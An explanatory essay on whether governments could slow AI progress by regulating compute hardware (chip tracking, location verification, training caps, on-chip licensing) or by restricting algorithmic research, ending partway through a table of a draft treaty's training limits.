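# Slowing AI by Regulating Hardware or Software, and Delay as a Bridge to Other Solutions

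## What drives AI progress and what each kind of rule restrains

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power (compute) and researchers find methods that achieve more with the same amount. Most proposals to slow AI would restrict one or the other, either by limiting chips, data centres or the size of training runs, or by limiting research, publication or the release of finished models. Supporters usually want more time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and before superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

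A government that wanted to gain time by slowing AI could restrict compute or methods. How much progress each restriction would stop depends on how much compute and methods each contribute, and researchers have measured the contribution of compute far better than that of methods.

### Effective compute

Compute can be measured as the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), or as the capacity of a chip or data centre, counted in operations per second (FLOP/s). A law could cap either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the examples of a ration of 10²¹ FLOP a month and a ceiling of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s on the hardware one actor may own, about five of Nvidia's H100 chips.

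Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers combine it with the hardware side in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later trains another with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient. The second model's effective compute is 15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the developer would have needed that many real operations to get the same result with the old methods. Effective compute therefore grew fifteenfold. It would have grown only threefold if a law had frozen training compute for the year, or fivefold if the law had frozen methods instead.

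The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also lowers the compute that a given capability requires. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argues that data may account for most of the measured gains. A government that restricted work on algorithms but not on data could miss much of the progress it meant to slow.

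### How fast each part grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

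Developers achieved this growth by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Most of the growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5x a year, while AI chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year. So a government that only stopped chips from improving would leave most of the growth in place.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from the compute that different models needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard historical estimate, based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months), a gain of about 3x a year. This estimate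 covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out the later training that has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover more ground. They placed 179 models on one capability scale by combining scores from 38 benchmarks, and then described each model by the equation

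C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since within a generation the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

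The 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x, and most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives 4x a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20x. If k is smaller, extra compute improves models less, so more of the observed progress must come from better methods.

Higher figures measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability that already exists, not how fast better methods push the best systems forward. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. The paper comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours restraint. For each capability level, it draws a line over time through the models that reached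 that level with the least compute so far. The lower figure is the median across capability levels, and the higher one is a weighted average. The paper's overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Two Alibaba models illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40x a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that the newer model costs more to run because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which offsets some of the saving in training. A critic in the post's comments said that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, which would inflate the rate, though he agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

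Catch-up can be fast because followers know that a capability is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count toward the follower's total. The frontier rate determines how quickly the leaders could still approach AGI with their compute held fixed. The catch-up rate determines how soon everyone else could reach a given capability on hardware too small to monitor, which limits how long a cap remains effective.

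Even at the frontier, estimates still vary widely. The October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still uses about 3x, partly because the cost of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, has fallen at nearly the same rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x. The newsletter essayist, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, guesses 10x when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Epoch AI published his warning that this number might change from day to day.

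Whether compute or efficiency contributes more depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is right. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth in effective compute are proportional to their logarithms. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, compute supplies about 60% of that growth. Its share drops to just under half if efficiency grows 6x, and to about 40% at 10x. Effective compute would grow 15x, 30x or 50x a year in these three cases. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) settles on 10x for efficiency and calls that conservative.

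This arithmetic assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate if compute stood still, and there is evidence against that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the newer methods were about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times, and nearly all of it comes from the Transformer itself and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. The extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact number deserves little trust, but the finding that the advantage grows with compute is more believable. Part of the seemingly steady progress in methods may have come from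 a few old inventions that became more effective as developers added compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the methods become.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also gives evidence that compute matters more. Over the period it covers, training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while efficiency gains common to the whole industry were 7.5x. But capabilities kept rising over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which the newsletter essay attributes mainly to better data. On present evidence, a government could say that restricting either hardware or software would have more than a small effect, but it could not say with confidence which would slow progress more.

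### Where a government could apply a rule

A developer needs chips, a place to run them, a plan for the model, many experiments and a final training run. It then decides what to publish and what to release. A government could step in at any of these points.

| Point of restriction | What the rule limits | Kind of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How many AI chips exist and who may buy them | Hardware |
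| Data centres | Where chips run, in what numbers and under what monitoring | Hardware |
| Single training runs | The FLOP that a developer may spend on one model | Hardware |
| Research compute | The compute that a developer may spend on experiments and other development work | Mixed |
| Research itself | Which methods people may work on | Software |
| Publication | Which findings researchers may share | Software |
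| Model release | Which trained models developers may offer or give away | Software |

Hardware regulation covers the making, sale, location and use of AI chips and data centres. Rules on chips and buildings are the broadest because they hold back everything that runs on the hardware, including medical and scientific systems that few people want to slow. In the Substack essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof rejects a moratorium on data centres for this reason. A training compute cap, which is a legal limit on the compute used to train one model, is narrower. It counts as hardware regulation because officials would enforce it by monitoring chips, and it leaves developers free to look for better methods within the limit.

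Software regulation covers research into AI methods, the publication of those methods and the release of trained models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such rules are harder to enforce than hardware rules, because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. A ban on some kinds of research would directly limit the discovery of new methods. A ban on publication would slow the spread of ideas between companies but not the work inside them. That work may be considerable, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

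Limits on release do little to slow the leading developer, but they restrain everyone else, who could otherwise run, modify or distil the model. Release is also the hardest step for a government to undo. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), but a few chips are enough to run a copy.

Limits on research compute belong to both kinds of rule, because the government would meter chips, as it does under a training cap, but would do so to slow the discovery of methods, which itself takes compute. Final training runs account for only about 10% of the compute that a company uses for research and development, according to felipecalerof, who adds that the figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. If the figure is roughly right, a cap on single training runs leaves most of a developer's research compute unrestricted.

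Actual proposals restrict AI at several points at once. Barnett describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a threshold, gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. He expects that a government would need at least some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

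Rules differ in force as well as in target. A slowdown lowers the rate of progress, while a pause stops a stated activity for a time. After GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause on more capable models. Governments can use a fixed cap, a tax or a licence. felipecalerof prefers caps where harm could arrive suddenly and taxes where it would grow smoothly, as with job losses. Most rules leave some sources of progress unrestricted. If chips or methods keep improving under a cap, then when the cap ends, developers can immediately use the accumulated gains, known as an overhang.

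### What the time is for

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers want more time because they fear that systems will become dangerous before anyone knows how to make them reliable. felipecalerof argues that extra time is most useful shortly before systems become dangerous, when researchers can experiment on systems close to the ones that worry them and use AI to speed up the work. felipecalerof also argues that staying at that stage without doing the research could make matters worse, because thieves and rivals would have longer to obtain the models.

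Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to establish which restriction would delay AI the most, whether on hardware, on software, or on the compute that developers use to find better methods. They also have to establish how valuable the extra time would be, given what people would do with it and what they would lose by waiting.

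## The case for regulating hardware

The case for regulating hardware rests largely on enforcement, because nobody can yet say whether compute or methods contribute more to AI progress. Governments can find, count and withhold chips, but they have much less power over ideas. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of this argument in 2024. They list changing the overall pace of AI progress among what governments could do by controlling compute, though they don't call for a slowdown, and the nineteen co-authors disagree about which policies would be desirable.

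The case for regulating hardware works only if AI progress depends heavily on compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers increased the compute used in notable training runs by a factor of 350 million over 13 years because they kept finding that larger runs produced better models. Researchers have measured this pattern, called a scaling law, in which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. A government that denied developers more compute would therefore take away their most dependable way of improving models.

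### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Large training clusters are easy to detect. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A standard server holds eight H100s and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. A site like that needs permits, a large grid connection and a building that may cover several football fields. An owner could hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder, because most data centres run ordinary computing as well as AI, and a satellite image doesn't show which one the chips are running.

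Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one customer uses a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Access to ideas is harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Once someone has downloaded a research paper, they can copy it almost for free, even if the publisher later withdraws it.

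Officials can also quantify compute by counting chips, looking up the speed, memory and communication bandwidth of each type, and calculating what a cluster could train. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its theoretical peak, so 20,000 of them would need more than a year and a half to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, even running constantly at that rate. Nobody can measure talent this way, since citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher will discover next.

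Finally, a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of them. It depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that lost access couldn't quickly build its own. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the chips developers mostly use for AI. A few governments could therefore restrict nearly the whole supply by regulating a few companies, at least while the industry stays this concentrated.

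Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two, and they rate data no higher than medium on any. They also explain why governments couldn't rely on regulating finished models, as they do with most products. A few chips can run a copy of a model, so officials would struggle to find every copy. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer never released. Some harms would spread far beyond where someone uses a model. Someone who used a model to help design a dangerous virus, for example, could send the design anywhere.

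### From the factory to the data centre

A government could regulate chips at every stage from manufacture to use. Some of the necessary tools exist, but most of them work only if the chip's owner cooperates.

| Mechanism | What exists in late 2026 | What doesn't exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Control of production and sales | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | A limit on total production |
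| Chip registry | Sellers' and owners' own records | A registry that follows every chip through each resale |
| Location checks | Nvidia's tracking software, on over 100,000 chips | A legal duty to use checks; tracking that owners can't disable |
| Data-centre inspection | Some audits by the US government and by Nvidia | Routine inspection that rival states accept |
| Metering on the chip | Related features in ordinary processors | Tamper-proof meters |
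| Training compute cap | Thresholds that trigger scrutiny | An enforced ceiling |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded 35 measures by how ready the technology was. A high grade meant that no technical obstacle remained, and a low grade meant that no working prototype existed. They gave high grades to monitoring for new chip factories and to shutting down existing ones in a way other states could verify, and a medium grade to restricting the equipment and materials factories need.

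One plan from Barnett and colleagues is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. There are only dozens of advanced chip factories, and a rival could use satellite images and electricity use to check that they had stopped, without inspecting anyone's computers. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the stock of AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early moratorium would stop most of the chips developers expect to use from being made.

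They suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if governments left existing chips and research alone. That seems too optimistic. If methods kept improving 3x a year, the chips already in use would provide nearly 60,000 times as much effective compute after ten years. The delay could last decades only if progress in methods mostly stopped when developers ran short of new chips. The evidence that newer methods work better at larger scale makes some slowing plausible, but it falls far short of showing that progress would mostly stop.

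A moratorium would also leave governments to find the chips already sold. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's summary of their work, adds that each chip could carry a unique identifier, and that the scheme could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

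A black market for AI chips already exists. US prosecutors allege that an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Smugglers allegedly diverted about $510 million of them to China within a few weeks and used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

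The price in the Russian case allows a rough estimate of how the alleged diversion to China would affect a cap. At about $37,000 a chip, $510 million would buy more than 13,000 chips. If each one matched an H100, together they could perform at most about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, close to the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical peak, so the actual total would be lower. But a few successful smuggling operations could still give an outsider much more than a hundredth of the compute used at the frontier.

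#### Checking where chips are

Location checks would make smuggling harder. GPS signals don't reach through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake, so most proposals rely on the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with an authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. If the reply took 10 milliseconds, officials would know the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but couldn't speed it up. The check would fail only if someone copied the chip's identity to another device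 near the server.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that software alone could verify chips' locations fairly cheaply, and that this would work best alongside a central registry. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was less favourable. CSET considers timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, the most feasible approach, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but finds significant shortcomings that it thinks supporters have neglected. CSET has no doubt that people are diverting chips, though nobody knows how many.

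Technology for locating AI chips has advanced quickly in the past year. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking built into hardware a low grade. That December, Reuters reported on Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in by timing its messages to Nvidia's servers. At first, owners could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single frontier training run may need. Nvidia hasn't named a penalty for refusing or, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a starting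 date.

The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package at the time of that report.

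The bill has gaps even as a tracking measure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the relevant passages. The Commerce Department could wait up to a year before imposing the requirement, and could choose site audits instead of electronic checks. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random, so owners might have time to move chips before inspectors arrived.

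#### Inspecting data centres

Barnett and colleagues give regular inspection of data centres a high grade because inspectors need no new technology to count chips. Inspectors would need a way to tell genuine servers from replicas, and would have to arrive without warning. They would also learn little about who was using the chips, because a customer in one country can rent chips located in another. The United States began restricting remote access in November 2026, but a rule about customers depends on records of who is renting the chips and what they run.

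Inspection is harder between rival states. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) without seeing commercial or military secrets. The methods are still prototypes, and nobody has shown that they would withstand a state trying to defeat them. If states didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, but they would also lose the use of existing AI systems. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspection between hostile powers.

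### Metering chips and capping training runs

Once governments know where the chips are, they could limit what owners do with them. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes building the limits into the chips. Phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved operating systems and makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. An AI chip could similarly be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its licence. It could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

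Aguirre would use these features to enforce two ceilings. One would limit the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The other would limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He argues that only a few large companies would need to cooperate, because so few companies design chips or own large clusters.

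*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how a licence could work even on chips with no internet connection. A regulator gives each chip a budget of operations, and a counter in the chip tracks how many it has used. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until the owner enters a new licence, which the regulator can refuse if the owner has moved the chip or broken a rule. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, so the basic idea is familiar to chipmakers.

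Limiting each chip doesn't limit each model, because a developer could split one large training run into smaller runs that each stay within the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore describe a system in which every chip attaches a receipt to its results. The next chip adds its operations to the total, and an auditor can trace the receipts back to the start of training to add up the compute used to train the finished model. The chips would need a supervising processor in a sealed case that shuts down if anyone tampers with it. Engineers call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, and nobody has built one for use at scale.

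Aguirre writes that current chips already have the hardware for a first version of his scheme, while Barnett and colleagues give monitoring through chip hardware a low grade. Both assessments can be right, because a crude version would come much sooner than a secure one. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Tamper-proof caps would take several years. The crude version might restrain companies that depend on their suppliers, but it would be less likely to restrain a state willing to take chips apart.

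Current policy goes no further than tracking. Nvidia's software can locate a chip but can't disable it, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, describes one of its clauses as a ban on kill switches in *The Chip Security Act*, but the quoted text only says that nobody may interpret the law as requiring one. Existing compute thresholds, such as those in the EU AI Act, determine which models receive extra scrutiny but don't prohibit large training runs.

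In the meantime, a government could enforce a cap through the owners of data centres. Barnett and colleagues rate highly both defining a compute threshold and monitoring or restricting chips in data centres, for instance by limiting the connections between chips. These measures would probably work within a country with effective regulators. Rival states that agreed to a cap would have to trust each other's regulators or let in inspectors.

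### How long a cap would last

Even a perfectly enforced cap would lose its effect over time, because better methods allow people with few chips to do what once took many. Suppose governments froze the frontier, and someone outside the agreement had only a fraction of the leaders' compute. The outsider would match the frozen frontier after

years to parity = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

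If methods improve 3x a year, making up for a tenfold gap in compute takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A hundredfold gap takes twice as long.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to parity with 1/10 of the compute | With 1/100 | With 1/100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The last column shows when a single chip could do the work of a 100,000-chip cluster in the same number of days. Barnett thinks compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible around that stage, when someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer GPU. Extrapolating any trend over five orders of magnitude is unreliable, but these figures suggest that hardware rules alone couldn't restrain AI indefinitely.

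The 3x and 6x rates are estimates for the frontier, while the 16x and 60x rates are for catch-up. An outsider trying to match a frozen frontier would be catching up and could distil existing models, which makes the shorter times more likely. But researchers measured the catch-up rates while leading developers kept producing better models for others to copy. A freeze would stop that, so the fastest rates probably wouldn't last.

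Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives similar figures in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Using the older estimate that efficiency improves almost 3x a year, he finds that an outsider would need a little over two years with a tenth of the compute and about four and a half with a hundredth. He expects efficiency to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on it and they have less compute for experiments, but warns that AI systems could speed it up by doing the research themselves. Either could change these figures considerably. At 1.7x a year instead of 3x, an outsider with a tenth of the compute would need more than four years.

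The formula also assumes that the outsider's compute stays constant. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, so an outsider who spent the same amount on a replacement cluster each year would gain 49% a year from hardware on top of the threefold yearly gain from methods. An outsider with a tenth of the compute would then reach parity in about 1.5 years instead of 2.1. One who could only buy old or smuggled chips would gain less, which is one reason to combine a training cap with controls on chip sales.

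Matching the frontier isn't necessarily dangerous, though. If governments froze the frontier well below the level they feared, the outsider would still have further to go. For example, if a dangerous model needed ten times the capped amount of compute, someone with a tenth of the cap would face a hundredfold gap, which would take 4.2 years to close at 3x a year. The delay from a cap therefore depends heavily on how early governments impose it.

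Governments would also have to lower the cap as training methods improved, or companies could train dangerous models legally. If training efficiency improved 3x a year, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in 4.2 years to keep the same capability out of reach. At 16x a year, it would have to fall that far in 1.7 years. A hundred-day run needs about 116,000 H100s at full speed to reach the original cap but only about 1,200 to reach the lower one, so officials would have to monitor far more sites.

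In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre accepts that his caps would become harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improved, and might eventually become irrelevant. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators test models on a broad range of tasks and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. The European Commission can already revise the thresholds in the EU AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. But regulators can only respond to models they have seen, and an illicit developer wouldn't submit its models for testing.

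Carlsmith nevertheless expects that a large coalition of states could keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. He thinks a pause of several decades would be much harder, because states can't easily verify that others have stopped improving their methods. The table supports his estimate of at least a few years if efficiency gains stay near the historical rate and outsiders have no more than a few percent of the leaders' compute. If either assumption fails, the delay could be a year or less.

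### Training across many sites and spending more at inference

Rules aimed at large clusters assume that developers need to keep their chips together, because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. This is becoming less true. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind trained a large model across separate groups of chips, with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them, and got comparable performance. They conclude that limits on how many chips can connect will lose much of their value.

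Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the memory of clusters they don't monitor, or require monitoring of smaller clusters. Intelligence agencies could search for secret projects, and internet providers could look for the traffic that distributed training produces, although a capable adversary might disguise it. These measures would affect many more people than rules for the largest data centres.

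Distributed training doesn't reduce the number of chips a run requires, however. A developer that spread 100,000 chips over a hundred sites would still have to obtain and power all of them. It could evade a rule that applied only to large clusters, but a registry that covered every chip would be harder to evade.

Developers can also get more from a trained model by using more compute at inference. Reasoning models already use extra compute to work through a problem at length before they answer. A cap on training compute alone wouldn't stop a developer from running a permitted model for longer or running thousands of copies on the same project.

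Aguirre's speed limit addresses the most extreme cases, but it wouldn't affect any system that used fewer than about 100,000 H100s. Barnett thinks dangerous uses of inference might need clusters large enough that governments would already be monitoring them. If a few chips were enough, officials would also have to monitor small clusters and inspect what people did with them. He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, when they could still leave ordinary use of AI mostly alone.

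### Why the option may disappear

Hardware regulation will probably become harder the longer governments wait. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett examines fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He starts from a regime similar to a draft international agreement by MIRI, where he works, so his analysis concerns strict and verifiable limits. A government that wanted only to require company reports or impose liability for damage would need much less control.

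The spread of chips is one problem for a cap on AI computing power. Most of this power remains in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the amount in smaller countries is growing quickly through both legal sales and smuggling. A cap depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, because if there are enough for one large training run, governments gain little from knowing where the rest are. States that expect an agreement might also stockpile chips, and may refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites.

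Companies and smaller groups are publishing better ways to train models across many sites, which makes scattered chips more useful. Companies are also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, researchers could improve methods by running existing models, and governments would have to control inference to slow the research down.

A dangerous model would be hard to remove. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Even an honest developer couldn't prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy. Barnett also expects restraint to become less popular as businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI, and as AI companies gain political influence.

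He considers losing control over existing chips difficult to reverse, and creating dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. A state's refusal to accept inspections is easier to undo, since a new government could agree to them. Because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first dangerous one, he recommends acting early. He would require new chips to have tracking that owners can't switch off, and would encourage small users to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. He would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections.

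Barnett's argument is stronger on the direction of these trends than on their timing, because he doesn't estimate when the window will close. Since August, Nvidia and Congress have both moved toward more tracking, which would help keep the window open. But tracking doesn't stop continued algorithmic progress, which Barnett lists among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse. Each algorithmic improvement reduces the number of chips someone would need to hide.

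## The case for restricting research on algorithms

A cap on compute would stay effective for longer if governments also slowed the research that lets people do more with fewer chips. Even people who propose this tend to dislike it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, still includes a research ban because they think a treaty that limited only chips and training runs would eventually fail.

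### Why limits on compute may not be enough

Steady progress in methods is the best documented of the three reasons Scher and colleagues give. As methods improve, officials would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and think it would be wrong to try. They see a research ban partly as a way to avoid much wider surveillance later.

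Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Steady progress gives officials time to lower a cap, but a jump like that might not. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP and someone discovered a method that saved as much compute as the Transformer did, a legal training run could achieve what used to take 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

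The remaining reason is that someone might find a different way to build AI. Today's leading systems all come from deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than these systems need, which means that much more efficient methods probably exist. If an approach modelled more closely on the brain needed little compute, a cap designed for deep learning would offer almost no protection.

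The danger of sudden jumps from new algorithms may be smaller than the Transformer's history suggests, because the advantage of newer methods seems to grow with compute, and inventors working under a compute cap would lose much of that advantage. But a cap wouldn't help against a method that worked well with little compute from the start, and past trends don't show how likely such a method is.

*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, similarly argues that bans on new data centres restrict only one part of what companies need, since companies could build abroad or improve their algorithms. ControlAI would instead prohibit superintelligence itself.

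Barnett and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the draft treaty, write that restricting algorithmic research "may not be necessary", but they say this only about their proposed moratorium on making new AI chips. They also describe a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, which includes a ban on relevant research and in which governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. The draft treaty lets factories go on making chips for permitted uses, so it relies more heavily on restricting research than a moratorium would. According to the notes to the treaty, even destroying chips would make a rogue project take longer only if methods didn't improve.

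### What the draft treaty would ban

The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits on training depend on the size of the run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

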